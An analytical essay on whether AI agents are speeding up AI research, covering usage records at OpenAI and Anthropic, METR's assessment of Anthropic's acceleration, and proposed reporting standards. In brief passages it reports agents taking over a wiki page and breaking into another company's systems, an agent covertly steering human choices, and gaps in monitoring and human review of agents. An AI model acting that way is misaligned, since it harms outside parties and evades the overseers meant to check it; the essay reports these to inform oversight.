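No AI company appears to have published a randomised trial of how much current agents speed up its research. The closest is probably a Google trial from the summer of 2024. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task and estimated that AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Assigning everyone the same task avoids the selection problem that spoiled METR's follow-up, but the trial did not measure the time researchers spend choosing experiments or waiting for results.

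A decisive trial would have to last several months and randomise whole teams, because colleagues given different tools would still share code and ideas. Each team would need a fixed allocation of chips, so that a faster team could not succeed partly by using computing power that the others needed. At the end, senior researchers who did not know which tools each team had would judge the value of the findings. Teams could also estimate how much AI had sped up their work, and comparing those estimates with the trial's results would show how far to trust surveys.

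A fourfold gain might be detectable this way with even a few teams, but a gain of 20% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between teams and projects.

If AI made a team four times as productive, a trial that took AI away would sacrifice three quarters of the team's output while it lasted. Researchers might also refuse, as METR's developers did. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, but a trial that lasts a few days cannot include a long training run. Publishing detailed results could also help competitors, which is the reason METR says Anthropic gave for its redactions.

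A company could measure how much each new model adds by giving it to teams in a random order, a few weeks apart. Comparing the new model with the previous one would disrupt work less than comparing it with no AI, because every team could keep using at least the previous model. The trial would mainly measure gains on work that teams can finish within those weeks.

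## Company records of how AI is used in research

Software logs what agents do, so a company can count their work without asking staff to remember or estimate it. OpenAI and Anthropic published such counts in 2026. The counts cover far more research than any trial or test, but the companies define the measures and decide which to release.

### Agent use at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's September snapshot. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

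An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Many of those hours overlap, because a researcher can start several agents at once and each agent can start subagents. Running time also doesn't measure how much research gets done. An agent might fix in ten minutes a bug that would take a person a day, or spend a day on an approach that never works. The ratio therefore doesn't show that agents did three times as much research as people, and its rise to 5.7 by November doesn't show that research output almost doubled in three months.

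The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures are based on customer prices, so OpenAI's own cost may have been lower. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

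Agent use also grew quickly outside research. In a separate account of its coding tool Codex, OpenAI reported that median use rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. Heavy use in research therefore partly reflects company-wide growth, and is weak evidence on its own that agents are automating research.

The snapshot also sorts the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research. Every category grew between January and August, including code for research and infrastructure, which was already the largest in January. Agents did notably more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of output. However, OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for it may take thousands of lines.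 Planning would probably be a small share of tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence of who does the planning than the token count is.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, and success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include much of the open-ended research.

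In the November follow-up, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An average success rate is therefore of little use for identifying which steps still slow research down.

### Claude's share of the code and of the work

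Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, as reported in *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code comes from other software rather than from people. By November the share had passed 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

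Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D. This figure comes closer to showing who decided what the code should do, which the share of code written by AI does not show. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), it is one of several measures that Anthropic plans to publish regularly.

"Leads" is level AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, where people mainly supervise and approve. In the imaginary project on worked proofs, a researcher at AL3 would tell the agent to filter the proofs, then to train two small models, then to compare them. At AL4, the researcher would ask whether more proofs help, and the agent would work out and carry out those steps. Anthropic rated its work on this scale and reported the combined share at each level.

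The rise from under 1% to 26% does not support Pistillo and colleagues' conclusion that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. They themselves report that people still make the most consequential decisions. People also still approve the work at AL4, and a combined share does not show which tasks agents lead.

Like code share, this figure can rise without agents taking over any work people used to do, if agents lead extra work that the company would otherwise have skipped. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure for this reason.

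In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic counts this among the work that would not otherwise have happened. The project would count as four years of AI-led work if a company weighted tasks by the time a person would need, but for very little if it weighted them by the human time actually spent. Two companies could therefore do the same work and report different shares of it as led by AI.

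Anthropic and OpenAI define success differently, so their success rates are hard to compare. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session only if Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction, whereas OpenAI counts some tasks as successes even though a person intervened. Both companies used an AI system to judge success, and Anthropic used another Claude, which might overlook the same mistakes.

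### More experiments and more computing power

These records are good evidence of how much work the companies delegate to AI and what kind of work it is. It is much harder to tell from them whether the models improve faster as a result, as OpenAI's figures on experiments show.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. A researcher who receives twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from an agent. Agents could also have caused the rise, by writing experiments faster or by repairing failed runs sooner so that chips sat idle less.

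Dividing the number of experiments by the computing power they used would help only if OpenAI also reported the size of each experiment, because agents might run many small experiments where people would have run a few large ones. More experiments may not mean more knowledge either. In InnovationEval, agents repeated near-identical training runs, each of which would have raised a count like OpenAI's. A more useful record would show how many ideas eventually improved a main model.

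OpenAI's records on technical support are easier to interpret. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Extra computing power is unlikely to explain the decline, since more experiments should produce more technical problems. Agents seem to have made troubleshooting easier, although the records don't measure how much time researchers saved.

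Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that estimate is right, running more agents would increase agent-hours much more than research output.

OpenAI says that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its usage figures. Acceleration can also be assessed from the models themselves, but METR (2026), in a July note on measuring agents by what they spend, points out that this evidence always arrives late, because a gain is visible only once a model has it. Usage records are available months earlier, so they are useful as a warning even though they cannot measure the acceleration.

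### What companies gain from publishing

Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit from looking advanced. Fortune (2026) noted that *When AI builds itself* appeared while Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. By November the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an article about why customers will find more work worth paying for. OpenAI also set its own deadline for a research "intern", defined the term, and took the measurements by which it met the deadline.

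A company can give a misleading impression without falsifying anything, by publishing the measures that rose and leaving out those that didn't. METR finds that reports of what AI has contributed to research are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. Salvaggio adds that the most visible gains are in easily checked work such as coding, and that progress there may not extend to the other abilities self-improvement would require.

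A company may want to look advanced, but it also has reason to appear in control of its agents, so its reports might overstate how much the agents do and understate what goes wrong. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's September report came out within days of evidence that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed.

Even so, much of what the companies published is unfavorable to them. OpenAI reported the interventions on longer tasks and the high failure rate on inference code. It also reported pausing some of its training after agents broke into another company's systems. Anthropic cautioned readers about its own figure for code output.

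Anthropic also published a comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. It collected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next, showing them only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 64% result therefore doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because it covers only moments when they went wrong. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, since the models faced the same moments.

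Published methods also help. OpenAI explains what an agent-workday is, so readers can tell that it doesn't mean a day's worth of research, though outsiders still can't check the number. Both companies report that delegation is growing rapidly and that people still choose the direction, and their agreement makes these findings more credible. The exact success rates deserve less trust, because they depend on AI judges and on tasks that staff chose to hand over.

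Independent access would help more. When Anthropic introduced its new measures, it said it planned to embed outside evaluators to monitor them. The first extensive assessment showed the limits of such access. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, and Pistillo and colleagues note that the assessors had planned to verify how much computing power went to safety work, but this check was dropped partway through.

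### What companies would have to report

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a common reporting standard, so that governments would not depend on whatever each company chooses to release. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to write the standard. Companies would report confidentially to the government, in the public documents that American laws require, or both, and outside assessors would examine the reports.

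| Subject | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Quality of review | The share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss |
| Speed of response | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy |
| Autonomy | The automation level for each category of task, and any line of research in which agents lead every task |
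| Resources | The computing power, training runs and tests that agents can use without asking |
| Reserved decisions | A list of decisions that only people may make, and any case in which an agent made one anyway |
| Quality of approval | The share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject |

The entry on autonomy addresses a weakness in figures such as Anthropic's 26%. Two companies might each have four research projects, with four tasks in each project: deciding what to test, writing the code, running the experiment and analysing the result. At the first company, agents lead one task in each project, a different one each time. At the second, agents lead all four tasks in one project and none in the others. Agents lead a quarter of the tasks at both companies, but only the second has a project in which they lead every task.

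Both companies would report that agents lead 25% of the work. A breakdown by task would not distinguish them either, because at both companies agents lead a quarter of each type of task, including deciding and coding. But at the second company, agents on one project choose an experiment, carry it out and use the result to choose the next one, while people only supervise and approve. If that project improves the agents themselves, a feedback loop is already running even though the company-wide figure looks moderate, so Pistillo and colleagues ask for a separate flag as well as a breakdown.

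Human approval may be a weak safeguard. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent was secretly trying to promote. Planting proposals among those that research managers review would show whether they do the same. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they notice. The managers' results would probably overstate their everyday performance, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

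Human review already covers very little of what agents do. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. At that rate, reviewing an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years, although reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency. Stopping an agent can also take much longer than noticing a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

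The flag for research led entirely by agents would depend on how a company divides its work into lines of research. If it treated all its work on training data as one line, a single project led by a person would be enough to avoid the flag, even if agents led every other project. The standard would have to define a line of research narrowly, and assessors would need access to project records to check that companies had applied the definition.

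## Whether models are improving faster, and how much of that is due to AI

If agents speed up a company's research, its models should eventually improve faster. By late 2026 there was good evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster, while Google DeepMind reported that its own were improving at a steady pace. The cause of an acceleration is harder to establish, because new training methods, hiring and extra computing power can also speed up improvement.

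### Estimating a change in trend

The usual method is to plot models by date and capability score, choose a break date T, and fit one line to the models before it and another to the models after it. If the two lines have to meet at T, the equation is

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date in years, b is the old rate in points a year, and b + c is the new rate. The acceleration is (b + c) / b.

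A one-time jump can look like a lasting change. Suppose a developer's scores normally rise by 15 points a year. Over the next 12 months it releases five models, three months apart, at the same underlying pace, but the third is a larger type of model that adds 10 points, which later models keep. A line fitted to the five scores rises by 27 points a year, so progress appears to have sped up by a factor of 1.8. The following year, scores rise by 15 points again.

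The measured pace of improvement also depends on the curve used to convert benchmark scores into progress. Under the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark counts as 1.8 times as much progress as going from 50% to 60%. Under another common S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, it counts as only 1.4 times as much. The choice of curve affects recent models the most because they score near the top of many benchmarks.

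A combined trend can also accelerate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini. This revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. The trend in the best model from any company can likewise accelerate when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

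### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's progress from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. Brinsa reports that the assessors did not try the unreleased models themselves and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

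The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and other analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration.

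The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would mean that part of the acceleration is not real. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, so the comparison could miss some of its real progress.

When unreleased models are included, a lasting change in pace looks more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The later internal models do not fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimate from 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. But there may have been both a jump and a lasting change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope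 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well.

An unreleased model has no launch date, so the assessment dates it from the day most Anthropic employees gained access. If a chart dated older models by public launch and the newest by internal access, the recent slope would look too steep. With a two-month gap between access and launch, for example, a year's progress would appear to take ten months, which would overstate the pace by a fifth.

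Most of the team concluded from all the evidence, including non-public data, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report that METR itself cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" work, where success is harder to define.

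### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they would have improved about 1.2 times as fast without the additional help from AI. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

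The best public argument that AI caused a large share of the acceleration is that some obvious alternative explanations fail. METR saw how much computing power Anthropic used for training and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. A single larger model cannot explain the acceleration either, because later models kept up the pace. The acceleration also happened while AI agents were taking over most of Anthropic's coding and beginning to lead some of its research.

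The timing is also a reason for doubt. The trend breaks in October 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and several months before agents led even 1% of Anthropic's research. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so its estimate requires that something else started the acceleration and AI then became the main reason it continued. That is plausible, because agents improved a great deal during the year, but a trend line cannot show whether the cause changed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it did.

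Hiring may also have sped up progress, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. New staff take time to become productive, so people hired in early 2025 could have contributed to faster progress at the end of the year. METR reviewed headcount data, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the speedup hiring could explain.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, calculated how much AI would have to help staff to double the pace:

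1. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods. If larger runs normally supply a third to a half of the progress and keep growing at the same rate, better methods have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and computing power grows as before, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in methods, or about 4 to 9 times.
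3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore puts the necessary uplift by October at perhaps 10 times, with a great deal of uncertainty.

The informal staff polls, which averaged 12, are consistent with that figure. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5, based on code output in the spring, is much lower. An uplift of 2.5 would account for a little under half of a doubling, using the Redwood Research constants in Kwa's conversion and leaving out the third step. For AI to account for 80%, the uplift would have to be about 4.2. So METR's estimate can be right only if agents became considerably more useful between the spring and October, or if Kwa's figure was too low. Staff did get stronger models in those months, but no published measurement shows that their uplift rose by enough.

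### Reasoning models as a rival cause

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. This training sharply raised scores on mathematics and programming, which make up much of what capability indexes measure.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

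A flexible curve can fit past data closely without capturing the real trend. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to the earlier models, tested how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about 2 to 3 times as fast. Several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. It also notes that around the same time, developers began using more computing power to run models, which makes the effects hard to separate.

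WeirdML showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The result suggests the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of tasks developers train for. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change might not show up in it.

Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that year's acceleration. In a comment on METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*) used this to argue that Anthropic's later acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's. When nostalgebraist separated the ECI by company, OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Both speedups were about twofold, and each company's trend was roughly straight before and after.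 If Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, its models would have sped up in late 2025 even without help from agents.

This is the most serious alternative to METR's explanation. It would explain why the acceleration started early and why there was no second break at OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily. METR's finding on computing power counts against one version of it, in which Anthropic simply enlarged its reinforcement learning runs faster than before, but does not rule out better training tasks or methods. Both explanations could be true, since agents could have helped to build those tasks and methods.

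The two explanations imply different trends over the next year or two. If the speedup is a late gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's trend should stay steeper but straight. It might even flatten, since *METR Time Horizons* predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power. If AI is increasingly responsible for progress, the trend should keep getting steeper, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. One year of data after the break is too little to tell a steeper line from a curve.

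The latest public scores are consistent with some acceleration across the industry but do not establish it. The best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024 when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI's newsletter described this as ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. The best score rose by an average of about 19 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and Fable 5.2, or 1.4 times the earlier rate. But this average is biased upwards because the period ends on a new record. If no model beat 174 until late April 2027, the average since GPT-5 would fall back to 14 points a year.

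### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

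The redactions make it harder to check why progress has accelerated than whether it has. METR's overall estimate of 2 is close to the 1.9 from the benchmark data it could publish, but readers have almost no evidence with which to check the 80% figure. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the question, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine them.

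METR's forecast has the same problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Without details of the bottlenecks, readers cannot judge how close AI is to making such contributions.

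METR disclosed two possible influences on its work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra summarises two conditions from the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automation, rather than computing power or other inputs, caused the increase.

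In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because models had reached the top of its best tests. Anthropic wrote in the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two.

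METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR still agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the pace of research and the warning it should have triggered.

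By November, Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's assessment and the wording of the policy.

The size of the acceleration depends partly on the baseline. METR's chart shows a recent pace of about 29 points a year, so a 1.9-fold acceleration implies an earlier pace of about 15. But METR's comparison period includes a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, and the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once kept up 18 points a year, the current pace would be only 1.6 times as fast. However, AI already helped somewhat in 2024 and 2025, and removing that help would lower the baseline and raise the ratio.

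The current pace of progress can also be compared either with the past pace or with what the pace would be now without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August statement as making the second comparison. On METR's central estimates, progress is now twice as fast as before but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without the additional help from AI, because other factors would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its earlier level anyway. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as Cotra summarises it even if AI itself had not doubled the pace.

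### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

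AI can write a high share of the code while models keep improving at a steady rate if coding was not the main bottleneck. The 88% figure is harder to interpret because a person who corrects one line may count the same as one who designs the whole change. It shows that people are still involved in most changes, but not how much time agents save them.

AI could also be making a difference even if the index is steady. If new ideas get harder to find, a constant pace requires more research effort every year. Agents may have supplied some of that effort at Google DeepMind. If so, its progress would have slowed without them unless it had hired more people.

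The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His interview was published on 29 November, after the October report. The two accounts could be partly reconciled, because AI can be a major cause of gains that arrive no faster than before. But the October report credited its above-trend model to computing power and investment, so the accounts differ in emphasis. The situation may also have changed between the two. The October report is better evidence on whether progress has accelerated, because it describes a measured trend.

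### The public record of discoveries

If AI speeds up research in general, public discoveries should be coming faster, which can be checked without capability benchmarks. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes around January 2026 in computer security, mathematics and algorithm optimization.

Security showed the sharpest increase, measured by the number of vulnerabilities that software projects disclosed.

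| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Share of 2026 total with a sign of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | At least 46% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 1.3% |

The low shares for Firefox and Microsoft may mean that people did not record their use of AI, or that they searched harder for vulnerabilities for reasons unrelated to AI. The numbers in the more serious categories also grew less. In one database, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number discovered rose by 45%. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, which could explain some of the gap, but a count of discoveries does not measure their value.

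METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that it was hard to say by how much. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a major preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, and AI helped solve three problems from established lists. The study ended before AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis that autumn, so its cautious conclusion is out of date.

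The results on optimization are the most relevant to AI research, and they showed no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running series. In the nanoGPT competition, where people try to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, AI made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Progress there had become more regular since September 2025, and some contributors may have used AI without saying so. In a similar competition for image recognition, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which was not unusually large compared with past improvements. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about 50 rating points a year, almost entirely without credited help from language models.

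METR called this a puzzle because AI systems had already beaten the best known results on several optimization problems at little cost. People may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities, and AI companies may keep their best training methods secret. The public record therefore does not rule out a large acceleration inside Anthropic, but it does not independently support one either.

### Different companies, periods and measures

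| Evidence | Measure | Comparison | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Since October 2025 against the previous 19 months | 1.9 times |
| Epoch AI | ECI, time horizon and mathematics | Reasoning models against others, since 2023 | 2 to 3 times |
| Epoch AI | WeirdML V2 | Same | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Its own capability index | Its own earlier trend | None significant |
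| METR on discoveries | Seven optimization series | 2026 against earlier years | None clear |

Epoch AI and METR appear to conflict mostly because they studied different periods. Epoch AI found an acceleration across the industry in 2024, and METR found a later one at a single company. Epoch AI published its study only six months after the date of METR's acceleration, so the study had little chance of detecting a second one.

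The contrast between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to explain, because both were describing 2026. Agents led 26% of Anthropic's measured research work in August, and about 12% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed no human steering or contribution. These figures measure different things, but neither company was close to removing people from the work. It would be surprising if a modest difference in automation doubled progress at one company and left it unchanged at the other. Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025, or a late gain from reinforcement learning, would explain part of the contrast even if both companies had automated equally.

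The companies' indexes could account for another part. Each company chooses its own benchmarks, and an index with more programming tasks would probably show a larger gain from recent training than one with more open-ended work. Epoch AI could reduce this problem by fitting the same break date to each developer's public models on the ordinary ECI. That would leave out unreleased models, which provide much of the evidence that Anthropic's acceleration has lasted.

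## Delayed models and slower releases

Release dates are public, so outsiders can follow them without access to a company's records. Several prominent models have come out late, disappointed their developers or never appeared at all, which suggests an argument that automated research is still some way off:

1. If AI systems did most of the research, developers would finish new models sooner.
2. New models still arrive late or turn out worse than expected.
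3. Therefore AI systems are not close to doing most of the research.

The conclusion follows only if slow research caused the delays. In 2026 the best-documented delays had other causes, and some happened because models had become more capable.

### Late compared with what

A delay is the difference between a planned date and the actual one, so it depends on the plan as well as the work. Suppose a team used to need 12 months to develop a model, and agents have cut that to 8. If the managers expected a bigger speedup and promised the model in 6 months, it will be two months late, even though the team worked 1.5 times as fast as before.

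Faster research also doesn't necessarily lead to earlier models. A company in close competition may well prefer to use its better methods to train a better model in the same amount of time.

Some models still arrive late, but a late flagship gets far more press coverage than one released on time. Developers also seldom announce firm dates, so "late" often means later than journalists expected. A delay is evidence against automation only if automated research would have made it less likely, which depends on what caused the delay.

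### Training runs that disappointed

The argument works best for projects that failed technically. OpenAI intended Orion to be GPT-5. The Wall Street Journal's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024) reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for it. Each took months and fell short of the researchers' hopes, partly because the company did not have enough varied, high-quality data. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That August it released a different model as GPT-5, which many users found a smaller advance than they had expected.

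Meta had similar trouble with Llama 4 Behemoth, a model of almost two trillion parameters that it announced in April 2025, before training had finished. According to the same newspaper's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), the company moved the release from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released it.

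Slow or unsuccessful research caused these delays, but people did most of that research because the agents of 2024 and early 2025 were too weak to take over much of it. The two cases show that human-led projects can lose many months to a failed run, but not whether today's agents would have prevented the failure or fixed it sooner.

Neither failure slowed the field as a whole. While OpenAI was having trouble with Orion, it made rapid progress with its reasoning model o1, and the best score on the ECI kept rising through the trouble with Behemoth and the lukewarm reception of GPT-5. A disappointing model may mean only that one method has stopped producing gains while the developer makes faster progress with another.

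A similar failure at OpenAI or Anthropic today would be much better evidence. An explanation of why a huge training run has gone wrong is expensive to check and has no simple score, and agents have done badly on research of that kind. However, OpenAI's agents already succeed on most of the routine checks they make on training runs, so they may catch some faults before they waste much time.

### Too few chips

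DeepSeek's V4 came out in the spring of 2026, well over a year after V3. The Financial Times' *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025) reported that the company had postponed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. The report relies on unnamed sources and concerns a model the press expected to be called R2, so problems with chips are a plausible but unproven cause of V4's late release.

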